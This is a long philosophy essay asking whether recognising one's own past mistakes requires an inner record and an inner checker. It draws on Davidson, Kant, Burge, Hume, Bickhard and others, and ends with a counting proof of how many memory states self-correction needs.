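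Davidson probably had something less demanding in mind, since he moves freely between the concept of belief and the idea of objective truth. On the least demanding reading that Roskies considers, a creature has the concept of belief if it appreciates that the world may differ from how it takes the world to be. She looks for evidence of this in surprise, which Davidson himself treats as a sign of having the concept. Wynn (1992) showed five-month-old infants a toy, placed it behind a screen, and then did the same with a second toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Other researchers have found that monkeys also look longer when something violates their expectations. Roskies takes these results to show that creatures without language can be surprised, and can therefore have the concept of belief.

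However, a failed expectation would also make an infant look longer. Roskies suggests that the infant might call up an image of the toys, compare it with the scene in front of it and trust its eyes over the image. She regards this as essentially recognising that a belief can fail to match the world. Yet a creature could do all this and only update its view of what is behind the screen, without judging its earlier view. She also acknowledges in a footnote that then-unpublished work by Susan Carey casts doubt on how researchers have interpreted some of the evidence for propositional attitudes in creatures without language.

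Davidson could therefore say that the infants were startled and not surprised. But he had suggested surprise as a way to tell, without relying on speech, whether a creature has the concept of belief. If longer looking, searching and learning don't count as signs of surprise, it is unclear how a creature without language could show it. And he would still need a reason to think that infants who lack the concept also lack beliefs.

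Roskies's remaining readings fall between these two. Having the concept might mean being able to ascribe mental states to others, even if one can't allow for false beliefs. She cites experiments by Hare and colleagues (2000) in which low-ranking primates approached food in the presence of a dominant male only when he couldn't see it. If the low-ranking animals were responding to what he could see, then ascribing a simple mental state to another animal doesn't require language. Ascribing beliefs may be harder and might even require language, and Roskies finds no compelling evidence that animals other than humans do it. But even if it does require language, this helps Davidson only if believers must be able to ascribe beliefs to one another, and she finds no argument for that.

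Another possibility is that a believer must be able to think of itself as a believer. This reading matters most for self-correction, because Ana can't judge that her belief at eight was mistaken without thinking of herself as having had it. Roskies doubts that belief requires this ability. It seems to her that a creature must be able to believe things before it can have beliefs about its beliefs. Davidson wouldn't accept that order, because he thinks propositional attitudes come only as a matched set, which might include beliefs about beliefs. His view gives us a reason to think the two abilities could arrive together, but we would need a further reason to think they must.

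Roskies concludes that Davidson's premises are all true only if "concept of belief" changes meaning during the argument, and then the conclusion doesn't follow. This is a persuasive criticism of the argument, even if some of her experiments are easier for Davidson to answer than she allows.

Beisecker objects to Davidson's strategy as a whole. Roger Fellows had tried to give better arguments that a believer needs the concept of belief and that having this concept involves interpreting what others say. Those arguments don't convince Beisecker, who doubts that the concept of belief is as important as Davidson and Fellows think. He himself requires that believers at least adjust their responses after repeated failures, a condition that doesn't mention the concept.

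### Could a solitary creature get the idea of error?

Even if every believer must have the idea of error, Arthur could be a believer if he could acquire that idea on his own. Davidson thinks he couldn't, and explains why with an analogy. Someone bolted to the ground could see which direction an object lay in, but often couldn't tell how far away it was. Someone free to move could work out the distance by looking from two places. Davidson thinks we get the idea of how things really are in a similar way, except that the two positions belong to two creatures who respond to the same object and to each other. He calls this triangulation, and holds that language provides the line between the two creatures.

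*Donald Davidson*, a set of teaching notes by Murphy, illustrates the idea with two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. Each learns to respond to the other's scream as it would to a lion. One evening, in poor light, one monkey reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other monkey now has an example of a mistake, and might develop some response to mistakes. A monkey living alone could also fail to recognise a lion and be harmed as a result, but on Davidson's view it could never think that it had got anything wrong.

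Davidson admits that he doesn't know how to prove that communication is the only source of the idea. Roskies asks why the communication must be spoken, when two creatures can also act together on an object. Her deeper problem is that before I can use another creature's responses to discover that the world is independent of me, I must already regard that creature as part of an independent world, and not just as part of how things seem to me.

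According to Cameron, Claudine Verheggen suggests that a creature might get the idea of error from conflicts within its own experience, either between present and past experience or between one sense and another. Suppose Arthur remembers a pool of water behind a rock and now finds dry sand. His experiences conflict only if we assume that the pool couldn't have dried up. Otherwise, he may have been right both times. Conflicts between senses are harder to explain away. If a stick in the pool looks bent but feels straight at the same moment, one of his senses must be misleading him, because the stick can't be both.

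Still, Arthur could deal with the stick without thinking about error. He might simply go by touch whenever touch and sight disagree, without judging that either had been wrong. The conflict gives him an occasion to form the idea of error, but it doesn't explain how he forms it. Likewise, one of Davidson's monkeys could react to the other's odd behaviour without regarding it as a mistake. Company doesn't seem to remove the difficulty, so the difficulty gives us little reason to think that Arthur needs company.

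### Learning, assessing and intending

Other philosophers have agreed with Davidson that a thinker must do more than behave in a reasonably orderly way, but have proposed a different further requirement. Whether we can state their conditions in behavioural terms depends on how strictly we define those terms. A behaviourist would avoid words such as "intends" and "understands", while an interpretationist would allow them as long as the being's behaviour supports their use.

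Jonathan Bennett's condition comes closest to the stricter demand. In *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976), he calls candidate beliefs "registrations" and says that a creature has genuine beliefs only if it is educable and inquisitive. According to Cameron, a creature is educable if it is disposed to change how it forms registrations in the light of past experience, and inquisitive if it is disposed to seek information. Bennett gives behavioural conditions for both. Suppose Malcolm's dog loses the cat in this way several times. If it starts to check the maple before barking at the oak, it has learned something about tracking cats. If it sniffs at both trees before settling on one, it is seeking information. The dog can do both without thinking that it barked up the wrong tree last week.

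In an earlier book, *Rationality* (1964), Bennett had come nearer to the idea of recognising a mistake. He asked what we would have to add to the behaviour of honeybees, which dance to direct other bees to food, before we could call them rational. Regular dancing isn't enough to make them rule-followers, so he imagined bees that also respond to breaches of the rule as breaches. He concluded that a rational creature must be able to express both general judgements and judgements about the past, and that this takes language.

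Suppose one of his bees flies where another has directed it, finds no flowers, and returns to perform a special dance that cancels the first. The hive would then have a way of marking errors. The bee that made the mistake might also perform the cancelling dance itself. But if it would dance the same way when a farmer had mown the flowers since its first visit, its dance would be about the flowers. We would have reason to say it was correcting itself only if it responded differently when its first dance had been mistaken and when the flowers had since been mown.

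Jane Heal, whose *Mind, Reason and Imagination* (2003) Cameron discusses, requires a thinker to understand that some steps in reasoning are better than others. The thinker shows this by taking part effectively in a practice of asking about and assessing reasoning, but doesn't have to follow any particular norm. The evidence is that it asks why, gives examples of good and bad arguments, and gets better at judging them. But describing this behaviour as assessing reasons already requires mental language. Heal's condition also differs from the ability to find one's judgements mistaken. Ana might infer from a single notice that every bridge in town is closed, then criticise that inference even if its conclusion turns out to be true. Conversely, someone could realise that a belief was false without knowing how to assess the reasoning behind it.

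Richard Moran thinks that a thinker must intend its behaviour and reasoning to conform to norms of rationality, and that merely being subject to those norms isn't enough. He argues that when we explain someone's action as rational, we are saying that it was justified from that person's own point of view. Like Bilgrami, who requires a readiness to live up to one's commitments, Moran makes the thinker's own attitude essential. Cameron suggests that an interpretationist can accept Moran's condition if the being behaves in a way that lets us ascribe such an intention to it. But an intention is itself a mental state, so the condition can't be stated without mental language, and it can't explain how a creature comes to have its first thoughts. Someone who intends to reason well has a motive for looking back over past judgements, but the intention could be entirely about what to do next.

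### Cameron's levels of thought

Cameron finds something promising in all these proposals but doubts that any of them marks the point at which thought begins. Bennett's condition would exclude a creature that already knew all it needed to know about its surroundings, or all it had room to remember, and achieved all its aims with that knowledge. It would have nothing to learn and no reason to be curious, but it seems odd to conclude that it has no beliefs. Heal's condition would exclude every creature without a language, which conflicts with how most people talk about animals.

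Cameron suggests that we don't have to choose. A being that gets a reasonable number of things right, and whose behaviour forms patterns an interpreter can understand, has a point of view in a very basic sense. It can do well or badly, and we can ascribe to it projects and thoughts that guide it. Learning and creativity make its point of view richer, and self-awareness and explicit thought about norms make it richer still. She connects these levels through the purpose of interpretation, which she takes to be seeing things from another's point of view so that new kinds of interaction and relationship become possible. For example, we can keep a dog company, but we need someone with a richer point of view to discuss whether an argument is any good.

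A being at the basic level can make mistakes that it never recognises. Cameron describes Nick, who notices that his glands are swollen, remembers that glandular fever causes swollen glands, and concludes that he has glandular fever. He then sensibly looks up treatments. This search is part of what lets us ascribe the belief to him, although he had no good reason to hold it. We could ascribe it even if he were unable to notice his error.

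Davidson would reply that nothing at the basic level is really belief. He accepts that there are borderline cases, but he thinks having a whole network of attitudes is dramatically different from having none. In his view, Cameron's basic thinkers are like the missile, because we explain their behaviour with richer concepts than it requires. Cameron can answer that her thinkers must do far more than home in on one kind of target. But she also says that how much to build into the idea of rationality is partly a matter of taste, and someone who wants a single threshold may find this too relaxed.

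The case for her view is that it keeps what is plausible in Davidson without the step he couldn't justify. The ability to recognise one's own mistakes makes a large difference to what a being can think and to how others can deal with it, but it doesn't follow that a being without this ability has no beliefs. So on Cameron's account, not every believer has to meet the strong form of the normativity requirement, although something like it may hold for believers with the richest kind of point of view. This doesn't affect the weak form, since a basic thinker's judgements could still be subject to a standard.

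If Cameron is right, one quick argument for an inner mechanism has a false premise. The argument starts from the strong requirement and concludes that every believer must store and check its past judgements. Without that requirement, we would have to show that a particular being corrects itself before asking what it needs to do so. Davidson accepts something close to the premise, but as an interpretationist he wouldn't accept the conclusion.

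## Why does self-correction seem to need an internal record and an internal check?

Even if some believers can't recognise their own mistakes, Ana can. The argument that she needs an inner mechanism to do so goes like this:

1. Ana's verdict at noon is about a particular judgement that she made at eight.
2. To reach the verdict, she must be able to tell at noon what that judgement was and that it was hers.
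3. She must go by what she in fact judged, and not by a guess about what she probably judged.
4. So something must have lasted from eight until noon whose condition depends on what she judged.
5. Her verdict must come from comparing the judgement with evidence or a standard.
6. So something must carry out the comparison.
7. So Ana has an inner store of earlier judgements and an inner assessor that checks them.

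Line 7 is stronger than lines 4 and 6 support. Line 4 requires a record, but Ana's text message to her colleague would be enough. She has to know that the message is hers, but the phone shows that it came from her number, and she can know her number without remembering anything about this morning. Line 6 requires a comparison, but not a special part of the mind to make it. Once Ana knows that the bridge was open at eight and that she judged it closed, she can conclude by ordinary inference that she was wrong.

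Line 3 is doubtful too. Suppose Ana remembers nothing of the morning and sent no message, but she finds yesterday's notice in her bag and knows that she always believes notices. She concludes that she must have judged the bridge closed, and so must have been wrong. The notice isn't a record of her judgement, because it would look the same if she had ignored it. Still, she has judged that an earlier judgement of her own was mistaken, and that is self-correction. But if this had been the one morning when she doubted the notice, she would have had no way to find out. So line 3 is more plausible as a condition on correcting oneself reliably than on correcting oneself at all. (The hoax newspaper makes similar trouble for line 1, since Ana could conclude that whatever she had judged from it was wrong without recalling any one item.)

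Someone who thinks the internal mechanism is necessary can answer that these cases depend on ordinary ones. Ana can read a message or reason about a notice only because her memory and reasoning already work, and a being that retained nothing internally couldn't read the message through to the end. Kant's account of memory gives this answer some support.

### Kant on thinking the same thing again

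In the first edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant argues that bringing back an earlier thought would be useless unless we were conscious that it was the same thought we had a moment before. Otherwise it would be a new thought that happened to resemble the old one. For example, someone who is counting will never know that she is arriving at a total if she forgets that she has been adding the units one after another.

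At noon the words "bridge closed" might run through Ana's head because of the judgement she made at eight, which would make them a record of it. But if she doesn't recognise them as something she thought, she can't use them to reassess that judgement. So Kant's point is about retrieval as well as storage.

In the second edition, Kant argues that for thoughts to belong to one thinker, it must be possible for "I think" to accompany all my representations, his word for perceptions, thoughts and the like. I must also be able to join them in one consciousness, not just be conscious of each separately. Otherwise I would have "as many-coloured and diverse a self" as I have representations. This supports the second half of line 2. To find fault with her judgement at eight, Ana must be able to think of it together with her judgement at noon, and to think of both as hers.

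Kant describes what connected thought requires, though, not a mechanism that provides it. A diary could supply the earlier thought for Ana to join to the later one, but it can't hold the beginning of a sentence in her mind until she reaches the end. Reading takes time, so a reader must retain something without rereading it. Kant's argument is therefore a good reason to think that Ana keeps some things in her mind for a few seconds, but not that she keeps a store of past judgements there for four hours.

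Recognising a thought as one's own also doesn't guarantee that it was. In a note elsewhere in the first edition, Kant imagines a row of substances, each of which passes its states and its consciousness of them to the next, as one elastic ball passes its motion to another. The last substance would be conscious of all the earlier states as its own, although it hadn't been the same person throughout. In the same way, Ana could sincerely apologise for a judgement that was really Ben's.

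### Burge on memory and criticism

Tyler Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993) begins with Descartes's remark that by the last step of a long deduction we can no longer take in all the earlier steps at once, and only remember having gone through them. Burge denies that the proof therefore needs an extra premise, such as "I remember proving line 3". He thinks memory keeps line 3 available along with whatever support it had, so a proof about numbers doesn't become partly about the person proving it. As *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998) explains, he holds that the justification of a belief kept in this way doesn't depend on such features of memory as its reliability.

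If Burge is right, nobody could reason at any length without an inner store. But self-correction needs something this store doesn't keep. As long as preservative memory works, Ana goes on accepting line 3. To find line 3 mistaken, she has to stop accepting it and still remember that she once did. That is a memory about herself and her past, which Burge distinguishes from purely preservative memory. In the case of the bridge, preservative memory alone would leave Ana at noon still believing that the bridge was closed.

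David Christensen and Hilary Kornblith object that memory is reconstructive and doesn't simply preserve content, so every inference that relies on it rests partly on experience. *Memory, anaphora, and content preservation* sides with Burge against them, but adds that his defenders have to specify a mechanism that preserves content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, the prevailing view is that remembering normally generates new content and doesn't simply reproduce a record, though this doesn't generally make memories false.

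If that's correct, Ana's recollection at noon isn't a copy of her judgement at eight, but it needn't be a guess either. If she would have recollected something different had she judged differently, then something lasted from eight until noon, even if it is nothing like a sentence in a file. If she would have "remembered" the same thing whatever she had judged, she is guessing, however vivid the memory seems. So line 4 still holds despite the change in how philosophers think about memory, although the image of a store becomes less apt.

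In a later paper, "Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge" (1996), Burge describes what he calls critical reasoning. Besides drawing good conclusions, a critical reasoner recognises reasons as reasons and can weigh and criticise them. To do this, she has to think about her own beliefs and normally be right about what they are, since otherwise her criticism wouldn't apply to anything she believed. Burge adds that the criticism and the belief must belong to a single point of view. If Ana notices that she has no good evidence for a belief, she immediately has a reason to give it up, whereas if only Ben notices, she may never hear about it.

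This strongly supports the idea that a critical reasoner has access to her own judgements, but it counts against picturing the assessor as an inspector in Ana's head. An inspector that examined her beliefs and sent her reports would be in much the same position as Ben, because she could ask whether to believe the reports. Burge's account requires that Ana do the checking, but not that a part of her do it. He also allows that young children and animals reason without reasoning critically, so his account doesn't set a condition on all believers. And it fits Ana's current beliefs better than the ones she has dropped, since she may have to scroll through her phone to learn what she thought at eight, as Ben would.

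### Bermúdez on thoughts and sentences

José Luis Bermúdez, in *Thinking Without Words* (2003), argues that a thinker can assess thoughts only if they have linguistic vehicles. A vehicle is whatever carries a thought, as a written sentence or a map might. His argument works by elimination:

1. To assess a thought, a thinker must be able to hold it in mind as an object, so it needs a vehicle that the thinker can consciously attend to.
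2. The sentences of an inner language of thought, if there are any, do their work below the level of consciousness.
3. Thinkers can attend to pictures and maps, but these don't display the structure that settles what follows from what.
4. That leaves the sentences of a public language.

Unlike Davidson, Bermúdez thinks that creatures without language have thoughts. He denies only that they can think about those thoughts.

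The third line is easiest to resist when the earlier judgement was simply false. If Ana marks the bridge with a cross on her map, walks down to the river and sees traffic, she can see that the cross is wrong. Bermúdez could reply that she has compared a map with a town. To think that she judged on poor evidence, she must consider how the evidence bears on the judgement, and a cross on a map can't show that. So his argument is stronger for criticising reasoning than for noticing an error. The first line is also questionable. When Ana says "I thought the bridge was closed", she uses words to specify her earlier thought, but she needn't be attending to any words she used at eight, and she may not have used any.

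Even if the argument works, it gives little help to someone who believes in an inner store. Public sentences can be on a phone or a sheet of paper as easily as in silent speech, and the text message is an excellent vehicle by Bermúdez's standard. By contrast, he thinks Ana could not assess a hidden inner code.

### Does the check need checking?

So far the assessor has seemed at worst unnecessary. It becomes a problem if we think a judgement is in good standing only when something has checked it. The assessor's verdict is also a judgement that can be mistaken, so it would need a check too. That check would need another, and Ana would never finish checking.

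David Hume gives a version of this regress in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), in the section on scepticism about reason. He begins with mathematics, where the rules are certain but we can misapply them. So we ought to check each result with a second judgement, about how reliable our faculties are. This second judgement is fallible too, so it calls for a third. Hume argues that every new judgement adds a doubt that weakens the original belief, and that nothing of the belief would remain, because no finite quantity can survive being reduced for ever.

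The arithmetic doesn't bear him out. Suppose Ana begins with full confidence, and let rₙ be the fraction of her remaining confidence that survives the nth check. After n checks her confidence is

r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ.

If every check removes a tenth of Ana's remaining confidence, about 0.35 is left after ten checks, and her confidence approaches zero as the checks continue. But if the first check removes a tenth, the second a hundredth, the third a thousandth and so on, her confidence never falls below 0.89. It is also unclear whether each check must lower her confidence at all. If Ana says she is 90 per cent sure and then learns that she is a poor judge of her own confidence, her figure may have been too low.

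Still, nobody could complete an endless series of checks. Hume thought that we keep our beliefs anyway, because nature makes us judge just as it makes us breathe, and because the checks become too strained to affect us after a step or two. On his account, we stop checking without having a reason to stop where we do.

Wittgenstein's remark about the second copy of a newspaper comes from a discussion of a similar problem. Someone isn't sure he has remembered the time of a train correctly, so he pictures a page of the timetable to check. Wittgenstein replies that the picture can confirm the memory only if it can itself be tested, and that otherwise it is no better a check than the second copy.

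A second copy of the newspaper can't check the first because both came off the same press, so any misprint in one will be in the other. That problem doesn't depend on being inside the head, so an inner check may be perfectly good if it has a separate source. The man might remember the timetable as showing 9.15, and also remember running onto the platform at 9.10 last week to find the train gone. Wittgenstein's example gives us reason to want independent checks, but no reason to prefer outer checks to inner ones or the reverse.

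Kornblith, in *On Reflection* (2012), uses the regress against philosophers who think that knowledge or good reasoning depends on our reflecting on our beliefs. If an unreflective belief is faulty because the believer hasn't examined it, then the belief she reaches by reflecting is faulty too, unless she reflects again. Kornblith regards reflection as more thinking, which can be reliable or unreliable like any other. He also points out that a creature can change its beliefs in response to evidence without having beliefs about those beliefs. For example, an animal that sees its prey leave a hiding place stops looking for it there.

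The regress refutes the claim that every judgement needs a check, but the argument for the mechanism doesn't need that claim. According to line 5, when Ana finds a judgement mistaken, her verdict comes from a comparison. The line doesn't require a second comparison to approve the first. Kornblith's animal isn't a counterexample either, because it has revised its view of where the prey is without finding fault with its earlier view.

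### Can Ana trust a check by default?

The usual way to stop the regress is to let Ana trust a check unless she has some reason to doubt it. Burge defends a principle of this sort, the "Acceptance Principle", which entitles us to accept what is presented to us as true unless we have stronger reasons not to. *Is Memory Preservation?* accepts that we can reason from what memory presents without first establishing anything about our memory. But it rejects as too simple Burge's explanation that memory transmits what we verified earlier.

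Default trust does stop the regress, but it also makes the assessor less important. If Ana can trust a check without checking it, she can trust her first judgement in the same way. At eight she had no reason to doubt the notice, so her judgement was in good standing although nothing had assessed it. A defender of the assessor might reply that trust must be something she can withdraw, and this seems right, since a being whose judgements stayed fixed whatever happened wouldn't be trusting them. But Ana can withdraw her trust when she sees cars on the bridge, without a monitor that was running all morning.

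McManus (1995), in *The Epistemology of Self-knowledge and the Presuppositions of Rule-following*, gives a different reason for taking people at their word about themselves. Hugh Mellor had argued that we must have some inner perceptual mechanism for telling what we believe, since we don't do it by magic. McManus asks us to imagine a pupil who keeps announcing "Now I can go on!" and then can't, time after time, and never notices. If this happened once or twice, we would call him rash. If it happened always, we would wonder whether he meant what those words usually mean, and in the end whether he was sane. McManus concludes that being generally right about one's own understanding and intentions isn't a feat that calls for an inner mechanism to explain it. It is a condition of our treating someone as having intentions at all. (Sydney Shoemaker's case against "self-blindness" makes a related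 claim about beliefs.)

This works less well for past judgements. Ana could forget every conversation by lunchtime, be regularly wrong about what she had said, and still be an intelligible person with a terrible memory. We would check her phone to find out what she had said. So, unlike our trust in what she says she is about to do, our trust in what she says about this morning depends on her record of being right. McManus also leaves one reading of Mellor's question unanswered. Someone can agree that general accuracy is a condition of having a mind and still want to know how people's brains make them accurate. But the answer would describe what produces self-knowledge in people, which needn't be part of what self-knowledge is.

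### Bickhard's system-detectable error

A check might also end because something happens that the being doesn't control. Mark Bickhard builds a theory of representation around this possibility. In *Interaction and Representation*, he takes seriously the sceptic's complaint that we can never compare our representations with the world, since any such check just compares them with other representations. If this were right, he says, neither animals nor machines could learn from error. He therefore requires a theory of representation to allow for system-detectable error, which the system itself can detect, even if only fallibly and occasionally. His requirement resembles the strong form of the normativity requirement, but he applies it to creatures much simpler than those Davidson would count as believers.

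He thinks the best-known theories fail this test. On Ruth Millikan's theory, for example, a state in a frog represents flies because of what such states did for the frog's ancestors. If a pebble sets off the state, the frog is in error. But the frog can't detect the error, because that would require knowing about its ancestors.

On Bickhard's own theory, a frog's error comes about in stages:

1. A small moving object affects the frog's eyes. This doesn't yet represent a fly. It sets up an indication that flicking the tongue is now possible, which need be no more than a pointer, in the programmer's sense, to the part of the frog that would do the flicking.
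2. The indication is linked to an internal state in which the flick should end, such as the one that normally follows eating.
3. The frog selects among the actions available, partly by their indicated outcomes. If there is also the shadow of a hawk, it may jump into the water instead.
4. It flicks its tongue.
5. Either it enters the indicated state or it doesn't. If it doesn't, the indication was false, and the failure can affect what the frog does next.

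The outcome in the second step has to be internal, because to indicate an external outcome the frog would already need to represent something outside itself, and the theory would be circular. The flick works only in surroundings of the right kind, but nothing in the frog explicitly represents what kind that is. When the frog acts, it presupposes that its surroundings are suitable, and the presupposition can be false. According to Bickhard's *The interactivist model* (2008), an interaction that goes outside the range the organism was prepared for falsifies the anticipation "for the organism itself".

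The outcome is largely independent of the frog's anticipation, because getting ready to swallow a fly doesn't put one in its mouth. So although the frog has still only compared one of its own states with another, as a sceptic might object, the second state isn't like a second copy of the newspaper. But a failure indicates only that at least one of the presuppositions was false, not which one.

### Must a system be able to detect its errors in order to represent?

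Bielecka and Marcinów (2017), in *Mental Misrepresentation in Non-human Psychopathology*, accept Bickhard's general approach but think he ties error too closely to failed action. Suppose a frog correctly represents a fly, but a bird snatches the fly before the frog's tongue reaches it. The action fails although the representation was right. Bickhard could reply that the frog had implicitly represented the absence of birds, but countless things could interfere, and it's implausible that a frog represents the absence of them all. The frog would do better to ignore the failure and try for the next fly.

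They suggest that the basic check compares two pieces of information for consistency. If the frog's ears indicate a fly and its eyes a bumblebee, one of them is wrong, and the frog can go by whichever is more reliable. Bickhard's comparison between anticipation and outcome is arguably a consistency check as well. Krystyna Bielecka later developed this condition in a book, which *I err therefore I think* (2019) summarises, and *What is Misrepresentation?* (Bielecka, 2025) again sets a coherence-based account beside Bickhard's. *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy?* (2020), a commentary on the earlier book, explores whether the drive for coherence guides how we acquire and revise representations in general, and argues that the apparent counterexamples to coherence as a guide to truth are not genuine.

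Consistency is a good guide only when the sources are independent, since two copies of one newspaper agree perfectly whether or not its reports are true. An earlier and a later observation may also both be right, as with Arthur's pool, so a check that ignored when each was made would wrongly flag a mistake whenever the world changed.

Animals that can't detect their errors are a harder problem for Bickhard. Bielecka and Marcinów imagine a dog that constantly hallucinates a fly and keeps snapping at it, though its tongue meets only air. If the damage is permanent, the dog can't detect this error. By Bickhard's criterion, it then isn't representing a fly, so it can't be misrepresenting one. To avoid this result, they borrow Millikan's appeal to history. They argue that the dog's representational mechanism evolved partly to correct errors, so it still has that function even though it no longer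 performs it.

Bickhard objects that if an exact duplicate of a lion sprang into existence, its heart would pump like any other lion's, yet on a historical theory it would have no function. He concludes that history makes no difference to how an animal now works. Bielecka and Marcinów think we need both notions of function, because history explains why a mechanism is there and its present workings explain what it does. Their compromise makes the strong form of the normativity requirement harder to defend. The dog itself can no longer find its mistake, and counts as representing only because it has a mechanism that was selected for finding such mistakes.

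*Error detection is not necessary for representation* rejects the condition as unmotivated and too strong. It argues that the condition would exclude representations that theorists have proposed to explain visual illusions. In one illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to Ana after she measures them. She can detect the error with her ruler, but whatever makes the lines look unequal never does. Bickhard might say that detection by Ana as a whole is enough, but he would then have to explain why the error belongs to her and not to the part of her visual system that made it.

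### From a failed anticipation to "I was wrong"

A system may detect its errors without correcting itself. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, note that some control systems revise their models through negative feedback without being sensitive to what the models represent. A heating controller might do this by raising an internal setting whenever the room stays too cold. More complex systems monitor a model's accuracy by comparing the model with several sources of feedback. This is nearer to assessment, because the result concerns the model's accuracy as well as the room's temperature.

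Bielecka and Miłkowski also quote Jerry Fodor's remark that Macbeth, who sometimes startles at a dagger that isn't there, is in a position to recover from his mistake, unlike a frog snapping at pellets. In the play, Macbeth tries to grasp the dagger and his hand closes on nothing. This is a failed anticipation of the kind Bickhard describes. But Macbeth can still see the dagger, and he wonders whether it is false and whether his eyes are at fault before he decides that there's no such thing. A frog that only became less likely to flick at pellets would have learned something, but it wouldn't have reached a verdict on what it had seemed to see, as Macbeth does.

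Bickhard's theory allows for this further step. He suggests that a second-level system might interact with the first much as the first interacts with the world. In his example, the first level always tries an action three times before giving up, and only a second level could represent that it does so three times. A second level might also represent that the first had anticipated a fly and failed to get one. It would then be dealing with an earlier state of the same being, as Ana is when she says "I was wrong". But this would work only if the earlier anticipation, or some trace of it, still existed for the second level to interact with.

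The basic mechanism also requires the frog to remain in a state that depends on which outcome it anticipated, from the moment it selects the flick until the flick succeeds or fails. Otherwise no outcome could count as the wrong one. That state is an inner record, though it can disappear once the flick is over. It needn't be an item in a store, and nothing has to look it up. The running routine may simply be set to continue one way if the expected state arrives and another if it doesn't. How small such a record can be is partly a mathematical question.

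Ana's judgement about the bridge doesn't fit this pattern. She believed the bridge was closed and took the long way round, so she never got to where she expected a barrier, and nothing failed. When she learns at noon that the bridge was open all day, she may have long since stopped being prepared for a barrier. To conclude that she was wrong, she needs something that still depends on what she judged at eight, and she needs to connect it with the state of the bridge at that time.

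## How much memory does self-correction require?

Suppose that one morning Ben asks Ana whether the bridge is closed, whether the library is open and whether the market is on. She answers yes or no to each. At noon she learns all three truths and has to say which of her answers were right. There are eight possible combinations of answers, so if she can do this whatever she answered, without consulting anything outside herself, she must have at least eight possible states between answering and noon. For n questions, the minimum is 2ⁿ.

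Ana's "state" at a moment is everything in her that could affect what she does later. The proof assumes she is deterministic, meaning that her state and what she learns afterwards together determine what she says.

### The proof for three questions

Write Y for yes and N for no. Three questions allow eight patterns of answers. If the truths turn out to be yes, no and yes, Ana should give these verdicts:

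| Answers at eight | Correct verdicts at noon |
|---|---|
| YYY | right, wrong, right |
| YYN | right, wrong, wrong |
| YNY | right, right, right |
| YNN | right, right, wrong |
| NYY | wrong, wrong, right |
| NYN | wrong, wrong, wrong |
| NNY | wrong, right, right |
| NNN | wrong, right, wrong |

No two rows have the same verdicts. If Ana had only seven states available, at least two of the eight patterns, say YYY and YYN, would leave her in the same state. At noon she would learn the same truths in either case, so she would give the same verdicts. But her third answer was right in one case and wrong in the other, so one set of verdicts would be mistaken. The same argument works for any other pair, because two different patterns differ on at least one question, and opposite answers to a question can't both be right.

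There are 2ⁿ possible patterns of answers to n questions, and each pattern needs its own state. Ten questions therefore require 1,024 states. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 settings, so one switch per question is enough to hold the answers. For the bridge question alone, Ana needs two states.

Tossing coins wouldn't help her if her verdicts must always be right. If two patterns could ever lead to the same state, any verdict she gave in that state would be wrong for one of them.

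Replacement requires none of this memory. If Ana only had to give new answers at noon, she could repeat what she had just learned, whatever she had said at eight.

### Which differences in the past still matter?

The proof uses an idea from the theory of computation, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in different versions in the late 1950s. The theorem concerns machines that read a string of symbols and then accept or reject it. Two strings are equivalent if the machine should give the same response whenever the same symbols follow both. The smallest deterministic machine that responds correctly has exactly one state for each class of equivalent strings. So its states correspond to the differences in its history that can still affect how it should respond.

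If Ana will learn the truth only about the bridge, YYY and YNN are equivalent and she needs only two states. If she learns about the bridge at ten and gives her verdict straight away, she can then forget what she answered, unless someone might ask again.

A vaguer verdict does not necessarily need less memory. Suppose Ana has to say only whether she made any mistake at all. If the truths could turn out any way, she still needs eight states, one for each pattern of answers. For any two patterns, the truths might match one exactly, and then she made no mistake if she gave that pattern and at least one if she gave the other. If the truths were bound to be yes, no and yes, she would need only two states, one for YNY and one for everything else.

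However, Ana does not need to remember her answers to admit that she is fallible. In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) says that anyone rational but capable of error should accept that they are wrong about something. Ana can accept this about herself without being able to name a mistake, and she would accept it whatever she had said at eight.

Rott (1999) develops a similar idea about belief in *Coherence and Conservatism in the Dynamics of Belief*. He wants a theory that takes earlier changes into account, and suggests representing a belief state as a function from sequences of inputs to beliefs. Two people with the same beliefs today could then be in different belief states, if the same later inputs would lead them to different beliefs.

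### Diaries, repeated calculations and tolerated errors

If Ana writes her answers in a diary, she can be in the same state at eleven whatever she answered. The proof no longer applies, because what she reads at noon depends on her answers. She still has to remember that she keeps a diary, but that memory is the same whatever she answered. The diary must be able to hold any of eight different entries, so Ana and the diary together need as much memory as she would have needed alone. The proof sets a minimum for whatever carries the information from eight o'clock to noon, and that minimum applied to Ana herself only because we assumed she had nothing outside to consult.

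A being that has forgotten an old answer may be able to work it out again. Earlier, Ana forgot to carry and gave 115 as the sum of 68 and 57. Suppose that by noon she has forgotten her answer, and Ben reminds her of the question and tells her the sum is 125. She can add the numbers in her usual way, get 115 again, and conclude that her earlier answer was wrong.

The count still applies here. If Ana might have given any of several answers, something about her must have determined which one she gave, and here it was her way of adding. There must be as many possible ways of adding as there are patterns of answers, and she must keep hers until noon. But she would have had that way of adding even if nobody had asked her anything, so it isn't a record of her answer. A state that distinguishes her past judgements therefore need not have been produced by them.

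Recalculation works only if Ana would make the same mistake again. If she forgot to carry only because a passing lorry distracted her, she will now get 125 and conclude that she was right at eight. The same thing happens if Ben teaches her to carry before she repeats the sum. A being that learns from its errors tends to stop repeating them, so it must either reconstruct the old answer before it learns or keep the old method alongside the new one.

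Ana can also save memory by tolerating some wrong verdicts. Suppose she remembers only whether most of her three answers were yes, and at noon treats all three as if they had been the majority answer. At most one verdict will be wrong, and she needs two states instead of eight. With ten questions and at most one wrong verdict, she needs at least 94 states, because there are 1,024 possible patterns of answers and each state can cover at most 11 of them, the one it matches exactly and the ten that differ from that one by a single answer.

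Ana may need even less memory if we count only how often her verdicts are true. If nine in ten of her answers are right, she can say "right" every time without remembering anything and be correct nine times out of ten, though she will never find a mistake.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that Ana's states must differ, but not how. She could store each of her three answers separately. She could instead store whether her first answer was yes, whether the second was the same as the first, and whether the third was the same as the second. This also gives eight combinations, with YYN stored as "yes, same, different". No single part of this state represents her answer about the market, but the parts together determine that answer.

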